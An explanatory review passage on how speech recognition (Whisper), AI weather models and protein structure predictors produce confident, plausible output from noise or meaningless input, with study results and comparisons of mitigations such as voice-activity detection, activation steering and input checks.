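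Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). They collected 301,317 files, mostly from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips, and used the labels to remove anything that might contain speech, singing or music. They also added white noise, pink noise and silence. Whisper large-v3, the largest version of OpenAI's model, wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of the files.

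The model mostly wrote the same few phrases. "Thank you" made up 24.76% of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another 10.32%. Less common ones include "subtitles by the amara org community" and the name of a transcriber, which suggests that the model learned these lines from video subtitles. In about 9% of the hallucinations, the model repeated a fragment in a loop.

This looks much like reversion, with the model falling back on a few stock phrases. The sound still has some influence, since "meow" is also among the most common outputs. But when Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 of the files to fixed lengths, at most 31% of the hallucinations matched the original file's output.

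Clip length also affected how often the model wrote anything. It produced text for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% at 10 seconds, 27.4% at 20 and 62.3% at 30. The 200 files were unusually prone to hallucination (70.5% of the originals triggered it), so the drop at 10 and 20 seconds is more informative than the rates themselves. In a related test, the researchers attached non-speech sounds to short recordings of speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Loops or known stock phrases appeared in 0.3% of the transcripts when each added sound lasted one second and in 44.5% when it lasted thirty. Recordings longer than 30 seconds need more than one pass through the model, and Barański and colleagues suspect that the extra rules for joining the passes contribute to these errors.

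*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) summarises an early study of the harm, in which Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38% were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. Invented text was more common for speakers who paused longer, and long pauses are a symptom of aphasia. The 1% isn't comparable with the 40.3%, because these clips contained speech.

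### Whisper had a way to decline

Radford and colleagues cut their training audio into 30-second segments and kept them all, including those without speech, which they sampled less often. For the segments without speech, they trained the decoder to predict a no-speech token where the language token would otherwise go.

The probability of the no-speech token did not separate speech from non-speech well enough by itself, so Radford and colleagues combined two conditions. The program treats a segment as silent if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the tokens it has written is below −1 (a typical token probability of about 37%). If the decoder writes "thank you" with a probability of 50% per token, the average is −0.69 and the program keeps the text, even if the no-speech probability is 0.95.

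The second condition protects quiet or unclear speech, but it also lets through any hallucination the model writes with high confidence. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov et al., 2026) reports that the model often writes hallucinations this confidently, and that the no-speech probability is often low in the same cases. The decoder that writes the text also produces both scores, so they aren't independent checks.

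Lowering the no-speech threshold helps some versions of Whisper more than others. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used a simpler check that ignores the average log-probability. For the medium model, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 cut the hallucination rate from 29.49% to 13.08%, while false rejections of real speech rose from 0.14% to 0.80%. For large-v3, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 cut the hallucination rate only from about 47% to 46%.

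The check also works only if the software running the model performs it. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program that companies use to run models in production, has no setting for the no-speech threshold. OpenNMT's documentation for another such program lists options to return the no-speech probability and to suppress blank outputs. When blank outputs are suppressed, the decoder has to write something, so the system can reject audio without speech only if a later check discards the text.

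Whisper's training data included non-speech audio, the loss measured its output on that audio, and one of its tokens meant "no speech", so its hallucinations can't be explained by saying it saw only valid data. The quality of the training transcripts is probably a better explanation. Aparin and colleagues point out that nobody checked them by hand, so some silence, noise and music may have been paired with arbitrary text. A video that ends with music and a caption thanking viewers would have taught the model to write "thanks for watching" over music. This is an inference from how the data were collected and which phrases recur, and neither Aparin's nor Barański's group tested it on the training data. If it is right, training taught Whisper two competing responses to non-speech audio, and the check that chooses between them often picks the wrong one.

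### Why the baseline rates differ

Three of these studies ran large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city noise, each up to four seconds long. Wang and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 99.97%, Aparin and colleagues 95.98%, and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala 76.08%.

The order fits what each group counted. Wang and colleagues counted every non-empty transcript. Aparin and colleagues counted the clips that Whisper's two-part check would accept as speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala removed more text before counting, because they discarded any text with a no-speech probability above 0.6, regardless of its confidence score.

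Hallucination rates also depend on whether punctuation counts as output. In Zolkepli's test on 42 clips of room tone, large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of the clips and at least a full stop for the rest. Barański and colleagues ignored outputs without letters or numbers. About 84% of their files also came from AudioSet, whose clips usually last 10 seconds, the length at which they found the fewest hallucinations. These two differences may explain much of the gap between their 40.3% and the rates near 100%, although no study has varied one factor at a time.

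### Removing the silence first

A voice-activity detector is a separate, usually small model that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. Software can then cut the other parts before the recording reaches Whisper.

Barański and colleagues tested two speech detectors on speech with added noises. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and invented words divided by the number of words spoken. This rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors, and without a detector it was 104.8%. It fell to 68.3% with WebRTC, an older detector, and to 8.0% with Silero, a neural network.

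They also tried filtering the output by collapsing loops and deleting phrases on a list of known hallucinations. This lowered the error rate to 17.1%, or to 6.5% when combined with Silero. The list has to leave out "thank you", the most common hallucination, because people also say it in real speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a similar list from one set of noises. On other clips from the same collection, it lowered the rate only from 44.25% to 38.75%.

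Detectors also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 61% for Silero on ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds, so up to about 40% of such clips could still reach the model. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala got a better result with WhisperX, which runs a detector before Whisper. WhisperX's average hallucination rate over three sets of noises, including ESC-50, was 5.24%.

### Retraining the decoder

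Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of large-v3 that cause hallucinations. Each layer of its decoder has 20 attention heads, components that select which other positions to draw information from. They switched off the same-numbered head in every layer, one number at a time, and measured the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K. With heads 1, 6 and 11 all off, the rate fell from 99.97% to 24.10%, but the model also made more mistakes on real speech.

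They then switched the heads back on and trained only those three, using 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. The result, Calm-Whisper, had a hallucination rate of 15.51%. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings, rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. Training the whole decoder on the same audio lowered the hallucination rate to 0.01% but raised the word error rate to 100%, apparently because the model had learned to write nothing usable for any input. Wang and colleagues chose the three heads using the same noises on which they later tested Calm-Whisper, so its hallucination rate may be higher on other sounds.

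Zolkepli's experiments show why training on non-speech audio alone is risky. He fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 configurations, each with and without 22,845 recordings of a computer voice saying common hallucinations, such as "thank you for watching". The models trained with these recordings wrote words for fewer voice-free clips in 31 of the 33 pairs and recovered more spoken phrases in 32. The model that wrote words for the fewest voice-free clips, 7.1%, was trained without the recordings, and it recovered only 29.2% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original model.

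In Zolkepli's preferred version, the rate on real voice-free clips fell from 99.9% to 47.8%, and recovery of spoken phrases rose to 82.7%. The starting rate is inflated because he collected many of the clips by searching for ones on which large-v3 wrote words. The gain in recovery may be inflated too, since the test phrases came from the same list and speech generators as the training phrases. The model also got worse at other languages, with the average character error rate over 58 languages rising from 30.5% to 39.8%.

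### Steering and projection

Other methods change the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, without changing its weights. They depend on some difference in activations between clips that trigger text and clips that do not. Aparin and colleagues looked for one in the encoder, before the decoder produces any text. They averaged each non-speech clip's activations over time and trained a linear classifier to predict whether Whisper's check would accept the clip as speech.

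Aparin and colleagues measured the classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random clip that gets through above one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the full test set, the classifier for large-v3 averaged 0.77 across the layers, with higher scores in the later ones. That average leaves a good deal of overlap between the two groups, though the paper calls them linearly separable. The signal also depends on the noise. For the small model, a classifier trained on one set of noises scored 0.46 on another, slightly worse than guessing.

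To use this signal, they ran the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the 10 to 25 features that best predicted a hallucination, shifted them away from the values associated with hallucination, and converted the result back into activations. The hallucination rate fell from 86.88% to 27.33% for Whisper large-v3 and from 72.63% to 14.11% for Whisper small.

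How much steering reduces accuracy on real speech depends heavily on the language. In English, large-v3's word error rate on the easier half of LibriSpeech rose from 2.11% to 3.70%. On the Chinese part of FLEURS, a multilingual test set, the character error rate rose from 9.29% to 59.92%, which makes the steered model close to useless for Chinese. Part of that increase comes from the autoencoder itself, which had not trained on Chinese speech. Steering only the last encoder layer would be a better choice for English, since it gave a hallucination rate of 29.03% with a word error rate of 2.38%.

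Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala intervene in the decoder instead. They compared its activations for non-speech clips that produced text with those for clips that Whisper rejected, and used singular value decomposition to find the few directions *B* along which the two groups differ most. While the model runs, they subtract from each activation vector *h* the part that lies along those directions:

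*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*hBᵀ*)*B*,

where *α* sets the strength. For large-v3, they used four directions in one decoder layer. The subtraction raises the no-speech probability on many non-speech clips, so that the ordinary threshold rejects them.

Applied to every input, the method cut large-v3's average hallucination rate from 47.2% to 0.85%, but it also rejected more than 10% of the speech in LibriSpeech. A gated version makes the change only when Whisper's first estimate of the no-speech probability is at least 0.05. Its hallucination rate was 4.09%, and it rejected 2.86% of the easier recordings and 1.40% of the harder ones. The baseline may contain an error, because the paper gives the small and large models the same rate, 21.35%, on one of the three sets of noises.

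The table shows results for large-v3. Because hallucinations were counted differently, the rates can be compared within a row but only loosely between rows.

| Remedy | Test clips | Hallucination rate | Word error rate, LibriSpeech clean / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-activity detection with WhisperX (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | ESC-50, UrbanSound8K, FSD50K | 47.2% → 5.2% | 4.06 / 5.87% → 2.67 / 4.74% |
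| Training three decoder heads (Wang and colleagues) | UrbanSound8K | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12 / 4.07% → 2.19 / 4.13% |
| Training with real and synthetic clips (Zolkepli) | 4,421 voice-free clips | 99.9% → 47.8% | 3.5% → 4.1% (clean only) |
| Steering in two encoder layers (Aparin and colleagues) | UrbanSound8K, WHAM!, FSD50K | 86.88% → 27.33% | 2.11 / 4.02% → 3.70 / 7.58% |
| Gated projection (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | ESC-50, UrbanSound8K, FSD50K | 47.2% → 4.1% | 4.06 / 5.87% → 6.17 / 6.57% |

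On these numbers, the separate detector seems the better option. Projection gets a slightly lower hallucination rate but makes transcripts of real speech worse, while WhisperX improved them and rejected none of the LibriSpeech recordings. Those recordings are audiobooks, though, which are easy for a detector. None of these comparisons includes faint voices or the halting speech in AphasiaBank, which would be harder. Changing the model makes more sense where an extra detector is impractical, or as a backup to one.

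### Do newer speech models behave better?

Some newer systems produce text from noise less often than Whisper, but the evidence is thin. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognising whispered speech and not OpenAI's Whisper model, includes a test on noise recordings that should produce no text. Two recent systems, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, each produced text for 25.2% of the recordings, and a third, FunASR, did so for 29.3%. The paper's own model, which learns to estimate how uncertain the signal is, did so for 4.5%. These rates are far below Whisper's 99.97%, but they come from a different set of noises, so they do not show how much of the difference is real progress.

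Developers have begun to add non-speech audio to training data to reduce hallucinations. Zolkepli reports that NVIDIA did this for its model Canary-1B-v2, and he tested a Malay version of Whisper trained the same way. The Malay model wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3, but it recovered 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8%. A low hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is better unless the test also includes speech.

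Wang and colleagues also ran Conformer-CTC, which has a different design from Whisper, on UrbanSound8K and found a hallucination rate of 13.52%. A CTC model labels each short stretch of audio with either a piece of text or a blank. It uses blanks often, even in the middle of speech, so writing nothing is an ordinary output for it. That probably explains some of the gap with Whisper, though the two models also had different training data.

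Whisper is still widely used. Zolkepli counts about 4.6 million downloads of large-v3 a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI still offers Whisper V2 alongside the newer gpt-4o-transcribe models, according to the *Create transcription* page of its developer documentation. None of the studies above reports a hallucination rate for the newer models.

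## Weather forecasting: a starting state made of random numbers

Unlike a speech model, which can return an empty transcript, a weather model can only return another map of the atmosphere. When researchers gave NVIDIA's FourCastNetv2 a starting state made of random numbers, its maps looked like weather within three and a half forecast days.

### Two ways to step the atmosphere forward

A weather model stores the atmosphere as a grid of numbers. The grid points of FourCastNetv2 are 0.25° of latitude and longitude apart, which makes about a million points. Each has 73 values, such as wind, temperature, humidity and pressure, at the surface and at 13 levels above it. A learned model turns the current state *x* into the state six hours later with one pass through a neural network,

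*x*(*t* + 6 h) = *NN*(*x*(*t*)),

and then takes its own output as the next input. FourCastNetv2 learned this step from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A numerical model instead uses equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture to calculate how fast each value is changing, and advances in much shorter steps. The equations tie wind, pressure and temperature together at every step. A network may learn those ties from the data, but nothing enforces them.

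### The FourCastNetv2 experiment

Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, began with a real state, the atmosphere of 13 September 2018, when Hurricane Florence was over the Atlantic. They added independent random noise to every value at every grid point. The noise's standard deviation was 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 35 or 50% of the variable's own, and they ran the model 30 times at each level. Each forecast covered 84 hours in 15 time steps, including the start.

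With up to 10% noise, the predicted track of the hurricane was about as accurate as without noise. At 20% and above, it strayed further from the real track, though even at 50% the storm moved in roughly the right direction. The model predicted too weak a storm at every noise level, including zero. The spread of errors in sea-level pressure across the globe widened during the forecast when the noise was low and narrowed when it was high. After 84 hours at 50% noise, 99% of these errors were no larger than 15 hectopascals (hPa). Normal sea-level pressure is about 1,013 hPa.

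In the second experiment, Lizerbram and colleagues drew every value in the starting state at random from a normal, lognormal, uniform or chi-squared distribution, scaled to match ERA5. Each value was independent of its neighbours, so the starting maps were pure noise. By the end of the forecast, sea-level pressure showed smooth, connected patterns for all four distributions. Most other variables also became smooth, but surface pressure stayed largely random. Relative humidity high in the atmosphere became smooth but kept some negative values, which are physically impossible.

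The pressure errors also shrank towards zero when measured against the real weather. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the random start contained no information about September 2018. Any map with ordinary pressures would have errors that average roughly zero.

### Noise with a shifted mean

Lizerbram and colleagues also tried noise with a nonzero average, which raises or lowers a whole field at once. These forecasts turned into obvious nonsense within a few steps, and the researchers left them out of the rest of the analysis.

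They suggest that some forecasts are smooth because the model imposes learned weather patterns on whatever it receives, and that standardisation may cause the others to diverge. Before each forecast, the program subtracts a stored mean from every variable and divides by a stored standard deviation, so that normal inputs centre on zero. A shifted field remains off-centre after this step, and the offset could grow as it passes through the network. They did not test this explanation for the divergence.

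The two kinds of noise also differed greatly in size, because the random part was a percentage of each variable's standard deviation and the shift was a percentage of its mean. For sea-level pressure, a 2% shift changes every point on Earth by about 20 hPa, and a 50% shift by about 500 hPa, far more than any storm does. Independent noise also largely cancels out between neighbouring points, but a shift does not. Measuring the shifts in standard deviations too would have made the comparison fairer.

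### Recovering a state or replacing it

Lizerbram and colleagues describe the model as robust, with some limits. That is fair for the hurricane forecasts, because independent errors largely cancel, leaving most of the real weather in the noisy data, and the researchers could check the predicted track against the true one. A random start has no true state to recover, so a smooth, plausible map made from it is a silent failure.

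*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on several models, including SFNO, the architecture behind FourCastNetv2. Starting from pure noise, SFNO and Microsoft's Aurora produced realistic weather fields, while ECMWF's AIFS and Google DeepMind's GraphCast produced only unstructured noise. Aurora also produced realistic weather from a picture of a cat after about 50 steps, or 12 days.

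The realistic weather was not copied from the training data. Lehmann and colleagues found no sign of memorisation when they looked for states much closer to their nearest neighbour in ERA5 than to their second nearest. Five random starts also led to five different sequences of weather, which would not happen if the model reverted to a single average map. The result is closer to imputation with no evidence, where the model produces one of many plausible atmospheres.

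Another of their tests shows replacement more clearly because the input contained real information the models could have used. They gave Aurora and AIFS the atmosphere of 1 January 2021 but labelled it 1 June. Within days, the forecast temperatures in East Asia followed the June pattern. A user who entered the wrong date could therefore get a believable summer forecast from a winter atmosphere.

Aurora did not recover when the researchers randomised its fixed maps of land, soil and terrain. Its forecasts degenerated into noise, even when the weather data were real. Small versions of Aurora trained without those maps were stable, so the weakness came from learning to rely on them.

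Models can also respond to a strange state in a physically sensible way. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) gave Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, a starting state with an area of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic. The low grew into a hurricane if it was strong enough. When they set the humidity to zero, the storm died out, as it should without moisture. If the model had restored normal humidity, the storm would probably have grown.

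### When the unfamiliar state is correct

A pull towards familiar weather does more harm when the unusual input is accurate. In *Robustness of AI-Based Weather Forecasts in a Changing Climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) used three models trained mainly on data from 1979 to 2018 to run ten-day forecasts from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049 that was about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023. The forecasts were skilful in all three climates, but most drifted towards the training climate.

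Forecasts started from the 2049 states cooled by 0.04 °C a day in AIFS and 0.07 °C a day in Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's forecasts also cooled by 0.03 °C a day in the other two years, so only about 0.04 °C a day of its drift seems to be a response to the warmer climate. GraphCast had almost no global drift because cooling over land cancelled out warming over tropical oceans. From the colder 1955 states, AIFS and GraphCast forecasts warmed by about 0.3 °C over ten days.

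Some of this drift may come from missing inputs. All three models cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost sea ice. The models receive no data on sea ice, so they could not account for the loss.

The same tendency can be useful. Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging AI-Based Weather Prediction Models as Downscaling Tools*, blurred ERA5 fields to resolutions of roughly 100, 300 and 500 km and gave them to Pangu-Weather. After one day, the temperature maps had about as much detail as the original data, with coastlines and mountain ridges visible again. Average accuracy fell only slightly. Over the first day, the global mean temperature was 0.004 °C too low without blurring and 0.196 °C too low with the strongest blurring. Mountains stay in the same place, so a model can learn where their effects belong. But if the blurring has erased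 a weather front, the model may produce a sharp one in the wrong place.

Koldunov and colleagues then started forecasts from two coarse climate models. Over the oceans and Australia, the forecasts became too cold. Over most other land areas, they moved closer to ERA5, which the researchers describe as a possible correction of the climate models' errors. The same kind of movement is an error when the starting climate really is different, as in the 2049 test, and a user can't tell from the forecast alone which case applies.

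Whether AI weather models underestimate record-breaking events seems to depend on what they are trained to predict. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that a physics-based model forecast such events much more often than AI models designed to predict the average or median outcome. But *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that AI models that predict a range of outcomes did better on record heat than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

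### Small perturbations that fail to grow

Tiny differences between two starting states should grow very quickly (the butterfly effect). *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this growth in two numerical models, where the smallest differences increased by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the learned models, differences grew more slowly, at a rate that did not depend on their initial size.

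The researchers trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions, through which errors normally spread to larger scales. They trained 12 networks of the same design on a simplified chaotic system, and errors grew rapidly when the data included the fast variables at short intervals. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather with one-hour steps came closer to the numerical models' error growth than the version with 24-hour steps, but its forecasts remained skilful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

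The missing growth may help explain why 2% noise changed the hurricane forecasts so little. It doesn't explain the random-state results well, because the learned and numerical models in this study behaved alike under larger perturbations, and even those perturbations were applied to a realistic atmosphere.

Learned models do not always remove noise. In *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024) repeatedly corrected several models' forecasts with real observations and used the results as new starting states. Small-scale noise built up over these cycles until the forecasts diverged. A filter could stabilise the system, but the filtered system had larger errors than traditional models.

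### What a numerical model does with a bad start

Lewis Fry Richardson calculated the best-known numerical forecast from faulty data by hand and published it in 1922. It predicted a pressure change of 145 hPa in six hours, about a hundred times too large. According to *Richardson's Marvellous Forecast*, which describes a reconstruction of the calculation, the wind and pressure in his data were out of balance. The equations turned that imbalance into large, fast gravity waves, in which air bobs up and down. Adjusting the starting data to restore the balance, a step called initialization, gives a reasonable result.

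Richardson's equations did not reject the bad data either. They produced a number that no meteorologist would believe, so the failure was easy to see. It would have been harder to see if the forecast had used many small time steps, which *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* notes would have given noisy results with reasonable averages.

Hakim and Masanam gave Pangu-Weather a milder version of the same problem, a dip in the pressure field with no matching wind. After an hour, air was flowing into the dip at about 5 metres per second. By six hours, the wind had turned to blow almost parallel to the pressure contours, as the Earth's rotation requires. The timing was also about right, which suggests the network had learned some real physics. But they compared the result with theory rather than with a run of a physics-based model, which they expected would need modification to handle the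 rapid oscillations from such a start. Their set-up also subtracted any change Pangu-Weather would have made to the average background state, so it could not show whether the model would have replaced that background.

Researchers have therefore compared learned and numerical models directly on small perturbations, but neither Lizerbram's nor Lehmann's group ran a numerical model on fully random states. Based on theory and cases like Richardson's, it is reasonable to predict that such a run would produce violent waves or crash.

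A smooth map may also hide physical errors. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) found that when a learned model forecast a storm from a real starting state, wind and pressure were further out of balance than in a numerical model's forecasts. Lizerbram and colleagues did not report a similar check on their forecasts from random numbers.

### Checks on the starting state

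In routine forecasting, a random state would be unlikely to reach the model, because weather centres produce the starting state by data assimilation, which combines new observations with an earlier forecast. In *Towards an end-to-end artificial intelligence driven global weather forecasting system* (2023), a learned assimilation system also began with pure noise, but its error fell to the normal level as observations came in. The observations supplied information about the real atmosphere that FourCastNetv2 never received.

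Smaller mismatches occur in practice. ERA5 is not available in real time, so forecasters have to start learned models from other analyses. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that this generally increased forecast errors measured against ERA5. The paper's remedy adjusts the starting state until the model's short forecast fits real observations, without retraining the model. This removed much of the extra error, but it uses observations from up to six hours after the nominal start. The method also improved Aurora's forecasts from a long-term average for the month, though these forecasts remained worse than those started from ERA5.

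The software around a model can check its inputs too. Anemoi, a package that can run AIFS, issues a warning by default when it finds missing values and then continues, but users can set it to stop with an error. It also raises an error if the number of fields is wrong. Random numbers in the right number of fields would pass both checks.

Lizerbram and colleagues suggest forcing variables to stay within physical limits, such as 0 to 100% for relative humidity. This would remove the impossible values, but they are one of the few visible signs that the input was wrong. A gate could instead check the starting state against the same limits and report an error. The negative humidity values in the normally distributed random start would have triggered that error before the first forecast step.

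## Protein structure prediction: meaningless sequences and destroyed binding sites

Unlike FourCastNetv2's maps, predicted protein structures come with a confidence score for every part. A user could in principle use these scores to spot a meaningless result, even though the prediction program cannot decline to produce it. Two studies from 2025 tested this, one with random sequences and the other with proteins whose binding sites the researchers had destroyed.

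### What the models take in and return

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write it as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 common kinds of amino acid. Each link in the chain, called a residue, has a side chain, and side chains differ in size, charge and attraction to water. Most proteins fold into a stable shape, but some, or parts of them, are intrinsically disordered, meaning they keep changing shape.

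AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2020, takes such a string as input. It searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a multiple sequence alignment. Two positions that tend to change together across the alignment are probably close together in the folded protein. The network uses this evidence, and sometimes known structures of related proteins, to calculate coordinates for the atoms.

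Co-folding models, including AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, predict the structure of a protein together with other molecules, such as a ligand, a small molecule that may bind to the protein. AlphaFold 3 takes the protein's sequence and the ligand's SMILES string, starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). This procedure produces sharp local detail, such as well-formed side chains, even when the network's placement of the atoms is uncertain, so an unsupported structure can look as finished as a correct one.

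A co-folding model outputs coordinates for every atom in its input, so it must place any ligand it is given somewhere. It could put the ligand well away from the protein, but its training examples come from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, in which ligands appear where they bound. If a ligand does not bind, the only warning a user can get is a low confidence score.

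The main score is pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test. The test compares distances between atoms in a predicted structure with the same distances in an experimental one. Part of the network learns to predict the test's result, which provides an estimate when no experimental structure is available. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, *Fold or flop* gives four bands: very high (90 and above), high (70 to 90), low (50 to 70) and very low (below 50). A score above 70 generally means that the backbone, the chain without its side chains, is correct. pLDDT estimates only local accuracy, so two well-predicted parts may still be in the wrong positions relative to each other.

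*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* compares AlphaFold 2's confidence scores with its actual accuracy on 10,215 held-out protein chains and finds the scores well calibrated. All of those chains had known structures. A chain that never settles into a shape has no such structure, so this kind of test cannot show what score AlphaFold 2 would give it.

### Random sequences that fold with confidence

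*AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures* (Pratt, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) began with an accidental finding. The researchers had scrambled the repetitive part of a human protein, mucin 22, into a random unit of 20 residues repeated ten times. AlphaFold 2 predicted that the scrambled version would form a β-solenoid, in which the chain winds into a coil and flat strands stack from one turn to the next. The prediction had an average confidence score (pLDDT) of 90.3, compared with 77.6 for the corresponding part of the natural protein.

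To test the effect systematically, they then generated three random units of every length from 5 to 30 residues and repeated each unit ten times, which gave 78 sequences. AlphaFold 2 predicted β-solenoids for 32 of them, with a mean pLDDT of 76.7. Sixteen scored above 80, and six of those scored above 90.

These sequences break no rule of chemistry, and a laboratory could try to make any of them, but it is doubtful that such a chain has a stable shape to predict. For chains without one, AlphaFold 2 has a recognisable output, a loose ribbon with a low pLDDT. It often didn't produce that output for these sequences, just as Whisper often didn't use its no-speech token.

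Since nobody had made these proteins, Pratt and colleagues had to judge the structures by physical plausibility. Some had stacks of negatively charged residues in their interior, where the charges would repel one another. In some natural β-solenoids, calcium ions balance the charge of such stacks, but the two models the researchers checked for this had no suitable place for calcium. Another model, with a pLDDT of 83.5, had overlapping atoms and water-avoiding residues on the outside.

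Verify3D, a program that scores how well each residue suits its surroundings, gave 20 of the 32 predicted β-solenoids an average score below 0.1. Sixteen of those 20 had a pLDDT above 70. Seven real β-solenoids all scored above 0.1 on Verify3D. However, Verify3D is unreliable by itself, because its pass-or-fail rule rejected three of the seven real structures.

Molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move under physical forces, gave more direct evidence. The researchers simulated two high-confidence models with internal charged stacks and one natural β-solenoid. Over a microsecond, the natural structure remained stable, one model twisted out of shape, and the other began to unfold around its charged stack. A separate disorder-prediction program rated eight of the 32 sequences as probably disordered, including seven with a pLDDT above 70. The evidence against the remaining 24 comes from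 the other checks.

AlphaFold 2 also gave conflicting structures for the same sequence. It returns five ranked structures for each sequence, and for one sequence the first was a β-solenoid with a pLDDT of 91.9 and the second was a long helix with a pLDDT of 87.2. Some real proteins do switch between two shapes, but a random sequence is unlikely to.

### How AlphaFold 3 differed

AlphaFold 3 predicted more β-solenoids than AlphaFold 2 did, 44 out of 78, although the paper's title could give the impression that it avoided these structures. Their mean pLDDT was 60.9, and only two scored above 80. These low scores flagged most of the results as unreliable, which helps only users who check them. Two other models predicted fewer β-solenoids, also with low confidence. ESMFold predicted 25, with a mean of 54.7, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom predicted eight, with a mean of 0.56 on a scale of 0 to 1.

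Checking a prediction with a second model therefore takes fairly little effort, but the result isn't always conclusive. For a fragment of natural mucin 22, AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 both predicted a confident β-solenoid, while ESMFold and RoseTTAFold All-Atom predicted something more disordered.

Pratt and colleagues are unsure why AlphaFold 2 behaves this way. It may have learned from the calcium-binding proteins that charged stacks are acceptable in a β-solenoid, but that would not explain the water-avoiding residues on the outside. All 78 sequences had at least one chance match in a large sequence database, but only three matched an experimental structure, and the researchers think chance resemblance explains only a small part of the effect.

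Such high scores are not typical of reversion. The behaviour is closer to that of the bracket model, which continued `())(` because the last symbol looked normal. Regular repetition is a real sign of a β-solenoid in natural proteins, and AlphaFold 2 may have relied on it and given too little weight to the charges. Pratt and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest a suitable experiment, breaking up the repeats with random mutations.

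### Ligands that stay in a ruined pocket

In the second study, *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered the binding site of a real protein, the human enzyme CDK2. CDK2 binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Positively charged side chains in the binding site hold ATP in place by attracting its negative charges.

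They picked the 11 residues whose side chains come within 3.5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of ATP and replaced them in three ways. Changing them all to glycine, which has almost no side chain, removes the interactions that hold ATP. Changing them to phenylalanine also removes those interactions and fills the pocket with bulky, water-avoiding rings. The third version replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity, such as aspartic acid with tryptophan.

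A physics-based docking program tries many positions for the ligand and scores each one for attraction, repulsion and overlap. When phenylalanine fills the pocket, the program should give the ligand's original position a very poor score. Masters and colleagues tested the physics with a more demanding method, funnel metadynamics. This form of molecular dynamics drives the ligand in and out of the site to estimate how often it would be bound.

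| CDK2 binding site | Where the four co-folding models put ATP | Simulated probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | In the site, 0.2 Å (AlphaFold 3) to 2.2 Å (RoseTTAFold All-Atom) from the true position | 0.61 |
| All glycine | In the site, in much the same position | 0.42 |
| All phenylalanine | Wholly in the site (RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1) or shifted but still drawn to it (AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1) | 0.00 |
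| Dissimilar residues | In the site, in much the same position | 0.00 |

The distances are root-mean-square deviations (RMSD), which measure how far the ligand's predicted atoms are from their true positions.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex that none of the models had trained on. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced the inhibitor even in the original protein. The other three models placed it correctly, and kept it in nearly the same position after all three kinds of mutation. This rules out memory of the exact complex, but MEK1 is a kinase like CDK2, and the inhibitor sits in its ATP site. The models could have learned from other kinases that ligands go there.

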